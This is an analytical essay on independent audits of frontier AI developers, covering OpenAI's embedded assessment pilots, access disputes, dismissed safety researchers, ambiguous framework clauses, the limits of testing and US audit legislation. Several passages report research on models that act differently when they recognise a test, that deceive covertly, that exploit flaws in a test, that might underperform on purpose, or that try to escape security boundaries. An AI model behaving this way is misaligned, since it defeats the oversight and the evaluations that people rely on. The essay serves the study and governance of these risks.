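Under the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November, its assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which can include source code, training data and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor's access depends on its task. OpenAI argues that some investigations need long on-site work with sensitive systems, while others can rely mostly on released models or public documents.

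Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. The team will look for signs of this during training, testing and internal use, and check whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is different from checking whether OpenAI follows its safety framework.

METR's job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations also plan a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not agreed on its scope when OpenAI made its announcement.

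Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. According to thezvi, OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how test results inform release decisions. An auditor of safety frameworks may learn more from the follow-up than from the first six weeks, because a framework is supposed to turn test results into decisions.

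### The critics' complaints

In its October proposals, METR asked for much more than OpenAI's terms allow. METR wanted to interview staff privately, publish promptly and say openly where a developer had limited its access. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted access to training code and the company's simulation tools for experiments on unreleased models. METR also proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, including an analysis of past incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for assessing alignment.

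The most serious complaint is about access to staff. Apollo can suggest people to interview at OpenAI, but OpenAI decides which of them it may speak to, so the company being audited picks the sample. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with bad news is unlikely to want OpenAI to know about the conversation in advance.

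Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its staff's internal Slack messages. Official documents record what a company decided, but messages can reveal who objected and whether anyone took the objection seriously. In the imagined release, the sign-off papers might show that both officials approved the model on time, while the messages show an engineer asking why nobody had tested longer attacks. Slack also contains gossip, personal matters and commercial plans, so a developer has some reason to restrict access. It could still let evaluators search the channels that deal with safety work, which would help them much more than no access.

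The narrow scope of each assessment is another problem. An evaluator might examine one training run thoroughly and have no findings about the next. A team hired to examine only the model behind the Hugging Face breach, for instance, might have missed the faults in the evaluation.

Apollo has complained about the terms it accepted. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought it might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Transluce said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's.

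Anthropic's terms for METR address several of these complaints, but not the one about the size of METR's team. Krell told Global Security Mag that auditors of large systems find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". This criticism is a little unfair to METR, which can say which areas it didn't reach.

### Why developers hold back

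Some secrecy protects the public. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Rivals could use a good description of a training method, perhaps to build a more capable model with weaker safeguards.

Like Brundage and colleagues, Apollo Research thinks an outside evaluator can solve this problem by reading the sensitive material and publishing only a conclusion. This is a good argument for limiting what evaluators publish, but a weaker one for limiting what they see, because they need to read the material to reach a conclusion.

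Evaluators can leak sensitive information, though, and attackers can steal it from them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it counts both as near misses and has since spent more on security.

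These incidents support keeping sensitive files inside the developer's building, as both companies' embedded arrangements do. They are less relevant to whether an evaluator on a company laptop should be able to read Slack. Evaluators could still remember secrets after they leave, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest.

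Working inside a developer can also expose the evaluator's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to protect held-back test questions. If the developer saw them, it could train a model to answer them, and the next score would mean little. An evaluator who uses the developer's computers therefore needs some assurance that the developer isn't watching the tests.

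The hardest disputes concern information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. According to CNA's account of the talks, this overlap is a major cause of disputes and redactions. Model architecture, the basic design of a model, is a likely example. A design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make the model harder to monitor, but Anthropic doesn't let METR see the architecture. METR might still notice the effect in the model's behaviour, but it would have more trouble explaining the cause.

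OpenAI's other defence is that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The Frontier Model Forum also calls outside assessment of frontier models a young field. Both are right that nobody has settled the rules, and a short pilot is a sensible way to find out which ones work. But METR had published its proposals a month before OpenAI announced its terms, so OpenAI at least had a draft standard to work from.

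### The right to say what was withheld

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the agreement. METR has a similar right at Anthropic, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report "will openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

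The right to disclose what an auditor wasn't allowed to see matters because it helps readers judge how far to trust a clean report. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 developers are in serious breach of their frameworks and an auditor catches 80% of breaches, so the chance of a breach after a clean report is about 8%. Now suppose that half of all breaches happen in areas she wasn't allowed to see. She catches 80% of the rest, or 40% overall, and the chance of a breach after a clean report rises to about 20%. A careful reader can use a figure closer to 20% if her report mentions the excluded areas, but will go on believing 8% if she has to keep quiet about them.

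Disclosure also discourages developers from refusing access. A company may care more about a public statement that it withheld the logs for its most capable model than about an auditor's frustration. Customers and regulators can ask about the withheld logs, and the next auditor knows to check them first.

But disclosing the gap can't bring the 20% back down to 8%, because the auditor still doesn't know what is in the logs. She also can't disclose a gap she doesn't know about, such as a training run that nobody mentioned. And many readers will see only the headline and miss the disclosure, as probably happens with most limitations sections.

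Other experts can't check an auditor's conclusion if the evidence for it is redacted. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can publish independent conclusions, but that OpenAI can limit how much supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But if Apollo calls the redaction unjustified and OpenAI calls it necessary, the public can't tell who is right.

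Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Suppose an engineer says a manager ignored a warning about the filter, and there is no written record. Apollo could say OpenAI had declined to confirm a relevant statement, but not what the statement was. Readers would learn that something might be wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was a trivial delay or a reason to stop using the product.

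METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR adds that it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR is honest about this limit, which helps readers avoid treating its review as approval of the secrecy. Someone else would still have to judge whether Anthropic could safely have published more.

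### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Both linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of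 leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI rejects this account. It says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it remains committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also says that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders judge. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss what they did.

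The effect on audits doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The remaining staff know that OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR, and that he says he was dismissed for talking to METR. Wang warned that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed too. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three said the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

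Suppose ten employees know about a serious breach, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the figure drops to about 18%. If the evaluator is also limited to speaking with two of the ten, it drops to about 4%. These numbers are invented, and real colleagues don't decide independently. If one person's silence makes the others more cautious, the chance that anyone speaks will be lower still.

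Fear may also change what people write down. An engineer who no longer trusts her employer might raise a worry in person instead of in a message, so even an evaluator with full access to Slack would find less concern than employees actually have.

Some of OpenAI's rules for assessors could add to this fear. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something that only three engineers knew, OpenAI can probably guess who talked. The private interviews METR proposed would help, but a published finding can still reveal its source when few people knew the fact.

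A developer could make staff less afraid to talk to an evaluator by writing down beforehand what they may share without asking permission. Employees could then talk about a skipped test without wondering whether it counts as a trade secret. If the company later dismissed one of them for a leak, a judge or an independent board member could check whether the written rule allowed the disclosure.

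## Whether the frameworks give auditors a standard to test against

Even if staff talk freely, an auditor needs a standard to compare the evidence with. Financial auditors check accounts against standards that the company didn't write, but an auditor of a safety framework has to use rules that the developer wrote, interprets and can change.

The rules in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate framework for legal purposes, vary widely in strength. OpenAI commits to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months, which an auditor can check from the dates of the assessments. But it says only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts, a statement it could hardly breach. Real commitments are difficult to audit when they contain undefined words.

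### One clause, two verdicts

One such commitment covers models under EU law. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting a model's risk, it will reassess the model and update its report on the model "as appropriate".

Suppose the imagined developer has adopted this clause. Its report relied on a test in which the weapons filter blocked 97 of 100 questions. Two months after the release, a university team spreads the same questions over several conversations and gets 20 past the filter. The developer's biologists read the 20 answers, decide in an afternoon that the answers would be of little use to a weapon maker, and leave the report unchanged.

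One auditor finds a breach, because the case for release depended on a filter that stopped almost everything. Another finds that the developer complied, because the case also depended on banning suspicious accounts, and because qualified staff looked at the result and had a reason for not acting on it. The auditors agree on all the facts, but the clause doesn't settle which of them is right.

The developer could redraft it like this:

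> If anyone gets more than 5 of the 100 reference questions past the filter, by any method, we will complete a new risk assessment within 30 days of learning about it.

Both auditors would now find a breach, because 20 is more than 5 and the developer did no new assessment.

The developer loses some flexibility, though. It has to spend weeks on an attack even if its biologists could dismiss it in an afternoon. It doesn't have to respond to an attack that gets only four questions through, even if they are the four most dangerous. Staff might also fill the reference list with questions the filter handles well, which is one of the ways organisations change to become auditable. Someone still has to judge whether five was the right threshold.

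A compromise would let a named official waive the new assessment within five days if she publishes her reasons. A compliance reviewer could then check that she published them on time, and an adequacy reviewer could judge their quality.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A real dispute of this kind began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without a safeguard the framework requires, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. California had just begun to require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group also alleged that OpenAI had broken state law.

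The disputed wording is in a table in OpenAI's framework. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning protection against a model that works against its developer's intentions while the company's staff are using it. That column sets no further condition. The column beside it describes the risk that such a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

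OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It said it had meant to require the safeguard only for models that also have long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release.

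An auditor could defend either reading. The safeguard column supports the Midas Project's reading, but OpenAI can answer that each safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it, and that another table in the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy. If the framework did require the safeguard, OpenAI probably didn't have it, because it acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

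Even an auditor who accepts OpenAI's reading has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Its system card has evidence both ways. The model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one test by Irregular, a security company. But US government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy".

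OpenAI also handled doubt about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution because it couldn't rule out High cyber capability. But when it couldn't reliably measure long-range autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the other safeguard.

The literal wording favours the Midas Project. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and auditors could treat frameworks the same way. That would give developers a reason to write clearly, but also to promise less. California's Attorney General would not say whether the state was investigating.

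The argument resumed after the Hugging Face breach. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*. Several experts thought the models had also reached the "Critical" threshold, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development. But one test for that threshold is whether a model can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were serious enough.

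The length of the halt is also open to dispute. It lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, that wording would let OpenAI resume development once it had written the specification, although OpenAI says elsewhere that Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development.

OpenAI promised to clarify the February wording in a later version of the framework, and by August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In the legal framework it published in May, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety measures and doesn't repeat the disputed requirement, so an auditor who used only that document would have less to check.

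### When a developer removes a promise

Anthropic changed its standard more openly. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a pledge to pause if the company lacked the safeguards that a model required. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the pledge.

Suppose a model passes a threshold before the required safeguards are ready, and Anthropic keeps developing it. Under the old policy, a compliance reviewer who saw the test results and security records could have reported a breach. Under the new policy, the reviewer could check that Anthropic had written its risk report, that the right officials had approved it, and that the company had kept up the protections it still promises. The reviewer could not report the failure to pause as a breach, so the company would get a better report even though the danger was the same.

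Even under the old pledge, a compliance reviewer could not have judged whether the thresholds were in the right place or whether a pause would have made anyone safer. Anthropic's reason for the change was that pausing alone might let the least careful developers set the pace. If that is right, a reviewer could have reported a breach when Anthropic had made the safer choice. But any developer could make the same argument, and a reviewer can't test it because it depends on what rivals would do.

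An auditor can still make such changes visible. She can test each decision against the version in force that day, which matters when a company puts five versions into effect in a few months. She can then list the findings that would have been different under the previous version, so that readers can see when a company passed only because it changed the rule. She could also use internal drafts and messages to find out whether the company changed a rule before or after realising it was about to break it.

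Auditors need dated internal copies of a framework to establish which version was in force at a given time, because the public version may be out of date. OpenAI, for example, allows itself 30 days to publish a material change to its legal framework.

### What test results can support

An adequacy reviewer doesn't have to accept the developer's wording, but she does have to judge whether the model is dangerous and whether the safeguards work. Much of her evidence comes from tests, which often support weaker conclusions than she needs.

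Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can clearly do it, but one that fails might have succeeded if the tester had used a better method. OpenAI accepts in its own framework that a one-time test gives only a lower limit. This is a problem for safety frameworks, since a developer that releases a model because it scored below a threshold is relying on an upper limit.

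The error can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a simulated cyberattack in which British government testers raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

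Good results in tests may not carry over to real use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model built to work for very long periods had shown unwanted behaviour during limited internal use, and that the company's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test.

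One reason is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from users, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

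To see what this could do to an audit, suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. The auditor will measure a rate of

2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2%,

which is ten times too low. She could correct the figure if she knew how often the model recognised a test, but models don't always write down their suspicions. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo uses this result to support its call for deeper access.

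These problems are most serious for alignment assessments, which test whether a model tends to act against people's intentions. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. The result shows that GPT-5.5 didn't underperform in a setting where it often suspected it was being tested, which is far from showing that it never underperforms on purpose.

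The alignment evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex was similarly narrow. Apollo found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. Its sabotage tests used short tasks in a simple simulated setting and didn't directly measure whether the model could hide sabotage from realistic monitoring. This evidence is relevant to whether OpenAI's staff could safely use the model on a large scale, but can't settle the question.

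Tests are still useful. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that test results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also values outside tests, but thinks the science is too young to use them to certify that a system is safe.

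### Testing one claim at a time

Researchers at Apollo and several other organisations have proposed a more modest use of tests, as evidence for one specific claim. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming, which roughly means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. An auditor could then examine each step of the argument. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is similarly specific.

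OpenAI's framework lists claims that a developer might make about a misaligned model. One is that the model consistently applies human values in new situations, and another is that the system's design leaves the model no way to act on a harmful goal. An auditor could hardly test the claim about values, because no set of tests covers every new situation. The claim about design is much easier to test if the developer makes it specific, such as "a model in this training environment cannot reach the internet". The auditor can give skilled people and strong models two weeks to try, and a single success disproves the claim.

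OpenAI now runs tests like this itself. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents the company means to isolate them from. An outside auditor could repeat the exercise. If every attempt failed, the auditor should report how much time and computing power the models had, because a larger effort might have succeeded.

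A developer could support several narrow claims and still leave out a way the model could cause harm. For example, it might show that a model can't escape during training and that monitors catch sabotage during ordinary internal use, but make no claim about what happens when an employee gives the model extra permissions. So someone also has to check that the claims together cover the ways harm could happen.

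*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and justify assumptions like that one. Other examples are the assumptions that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The paper argues that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, and proposes halting development when the justification is inadequate. Applied strictly, this rule might stop most frontier development, so few developers are likely to accept it voluntarily.

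### Audit cards

Even if auditors have no power to halt development, stating their assumptions helps readers interpret the result. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard format for reporting them. A card covers who did the evaluation, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also gives the result's justifications, assumptions and limitations.

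A card for the filter test in the imagined release might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Two biologists and a security engineer |
| What | The weapons filter on the public product, but not on internal versions |
| How | 100 questions, each asked in a single conversation |
| Access | Three weeks, without the filter's code |
| Choice and payment | The developer chose the evaluators and paid a fixed fee |
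| Review | Nobody outside the team checked the work |
| Main assumption | An attacker will ask everything in one conversation |
| Result lapses when | The developer changes the filter |

In the earlier example of a harmful release, the attacker spread his questions over dozens of conversations. A chief executive who had read this card would have known that nobody had tested for this kind of attack. But evaluators can only write down the assumptions they notice, and this one is easier to notice after an attack.

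Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Eighteen discussed their limitations and 12 stated their assumptions. Only seven gave any information about access and resources, and three about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were, and practice may have improved since.

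In at least one sign of improvement, several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to NPR, SecureBio said in a disclosure under this standard that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra before release, and that it got four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. With this disclosure, readers can give SecureBio's findings less weight than they would after a full month of testing.

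### When the answer is "cannot be determined"

An honest auditor will sometimes have to report that she can't tell whether a developer complied, or whether a safeguard is good enough. Financial auditors can already decline to give an opinion when they lack evidence. Such a report may frustrate an AI developer's customers, but it is more useful than a guess.

Suppose auditors examine 100 developers, 30 of which are in breach. In 60 cases the evidence is good, and the auditors correctly find 10 breaches and 50 developers in compliance. In the other 40 cases they can't tell, and half of those developers are in breach. If the auditors report all 40 as compliant, they will issue 90 clean reports, and 20 of them, or 22%, will be wrong. If they report "cannot be determined" instead, all 50 clean reports will be right, and readers will know to be careful with those 40.

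An inconclusive finding is only useful if the auditor explains what prevented a verdict. If the developer withheld records, the auditor should count that against the developer, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Otherwise a developer in breach could get a milder verdict by hiding the evidence. If the framework's wording was too vague, the developer can redraft it before the next audit. If nobody knows how to measure the capability, the developer can't fix the problem quickly, and the framework should specify what happens in the meantime.

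OpenAI has sometimes taken precautions because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. In August 2026, before it had finished assessing Astra, it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's legal framework describes earlier cases in which the company treated a threshold as crossed for the same reason, but doesn't commit the company to doing so every time.

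A framework could make that promise for relatively light precautions, and require stronger evidence before a developer has to halt. Since tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability, a developer that halted whenever it was in doubt might never release anything. "Cannot be determined" would have been a fair finding on GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to monitor internal use closely enough to stop harmful actions, but could still have released the model.

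## What happens after an adverse finding

Most of the laws and agreements on auditing frontier developers don't require any official to act when an auditor submits an adverse finding. This is true even when the verdict is clear, as it would be if the auditor of the imagined release found that staff had run the weapons test only on an earlier version of the model, when the framework told them to run it on the final version.

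### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require these audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028 each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. This is a compliance review, so a developer that never promised the weapons test in its framework could pass without running it.

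The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the governor's signature, requires the auditor to describe and explain any "material deviations" and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough power to carry it out. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer must also describe and justify its redactions.

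The Attorney General can then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The bill is weakest between the audit report and a lawsuit. Officials must review reports of serious safety incidents, but the bill doesn't require them to review audit reports. The developer can ignore the auditor's recommendations, though skipping the test again could bring a larger fine. The bill gives no one the power to hold back the model because of an audit finding.

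The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. It can't tie the fee to the audit's result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The bill doesn't define that term, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers a joint business group like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic.

### California, New York and the voluntary agreements

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Virginia has only told officials to study whether licensed verifiers would be feasible, as DLA Piper (2026) reports.

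California signed two audit laws on 9 September 2026, but they mostly regulate auditors. Under SB 813, the state will designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations, using criteria due by 2028. No developer has to hire one, according to the bill's text as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated auditor must report to the state every year on its own methods and funding, but not on what it found at its clients, so if it discovered the skipped test, the law wouldn't require anyone to tell the state.

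The other law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A March draft also covered reports of misconduct by auditors, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Under SB 813, an auditor could lose its designation for a conflict of interest or a misleading report, which might discourage leniency. But California's agency would first have to notice the leniency, and a developer could still hire an auditor that the state hasn't designated.

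The EU's Code of Practice and the White House Accord are both voluntary, but the Code is backed by the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce. A developer that ignored a finding under the Accord would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The strongest American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September 2026 it was still in a House committee. Its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress might combine it with other AI bills in time for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

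The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, contains two kinds of audit. The first is an annual compliance review much like the one in Illinois, but with stronger enforcement. Developers could be fined up to $1 million per day of violation, and the federal Attorney General could ask a court to order them to comply. A judge could therefore make the imagined developer run the missing test. Auditors would also have the right to access staff and systems, whereas the Illinois bill mentions only materials.

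The second audit is an adequacy review for the very largest developers, by a verifier with a licence from the Commerce Department. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it wouldn't fix detailed technical standards in law. The verifier would report at least every six months, on this timetable:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
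2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it has responded or will respond to the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier says whether that response is good enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary of the findings with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

This deals with two of the problems in Illinois. The developer can't delay or edit the report before the government sees it, and a weak response goes on record as weak. But the bill doesn't itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It leaves that to regulations, which must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

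If the verifier thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary may then stop the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods. Anyone who deliberately violates such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

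A skipped weapons test probably wouldn't qualify as an imminent risk, because it leaves the danger unknown. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary, argues that under the bill the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events". That is a little unfair, given the daily fines and court orders. The criticism applies better to the adequacy review, where a verifier could report for years that the safeguards were too weak without anyone having clear authority to stop the model.

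Even the meaning of "too weak" could cause disputes. Under the bill, a level of protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. The verifier could still approve the model if it expected more than $1 billion in benefits. Another verifier might look at the same test results, expect less than $1 billion in benefits, and reject the model.

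The table compares the measures. A dash means that the accounts described here give no rule.

| Measure and status | Who it covers | What the auditor checks | Who can audit | Who receives the findings | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | The developer, then the state and the public, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
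| California SB 813: signed September 2026, criteria due by 2028 | Nobody has to take part | Risks of AI systems | Auditors that the state designates as expert | – | The auditor can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405: signed September 2026 | AI auditors | – | Auditors on a state register | – | – |
| New York's RAISE Act: in effect from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No audit required | – | – | – |
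| FRONTIER Act, compliance: bill in committee, September 2026 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Compliance with the developer's framework | As in Illinois | The developer, then federal officials and the public, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million a day; court order to comply |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy: same bill | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are enough | Verifiers with a federal licence | The Commerce Department and the developer together, then the public, with redactions | Written reply; stop order if catastrophe is imminent |
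| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, Commission powers due from August 2026 | Developers that sign | Systemic risk | – | The Commission can request information | The Commission can recall a model |
| White House Accord: signed September 2026 | Signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI | – | Independent auditors or evaluators | – | No legal penalty |

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audits may never happen, because the bill would override state laws on auditing frontier developers. Illinois has partly planned for this, since developers could satisfy the state's rules by following equivalent federal ones (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

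### What a breach is likely to cost

Suppose that skipping the weapons test is worth $100 million to the imagined developer, because the model reaches the market ten weeks earlier. There is a 50% chance that an auditor finds the breach. If she does, there is an 80% chance that she reports it, and then a 25% chance that a regulator imposes a $10 million fine. The expected cost of the breach is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × $10 million = $1 million,

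or a hundredth of what the developer gains. The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time, and then several together.

| Change | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| None | $1 million |
| The auditor always finds the breach | $2 million |
| The auditor always reports what she finds | $1.25 million |
| The regulator always imposes the fine | $4 million |
| All three are certain | $10 million |
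| The fine is $100 million | $10 million |
| The fine is $1 billion | $100 million |
| The regulator stops the release instead, at a cost of $300 million | $30 million |
| The regulator can stop the release, and the chances rise to 80%, 90% and 75% | $162 million |

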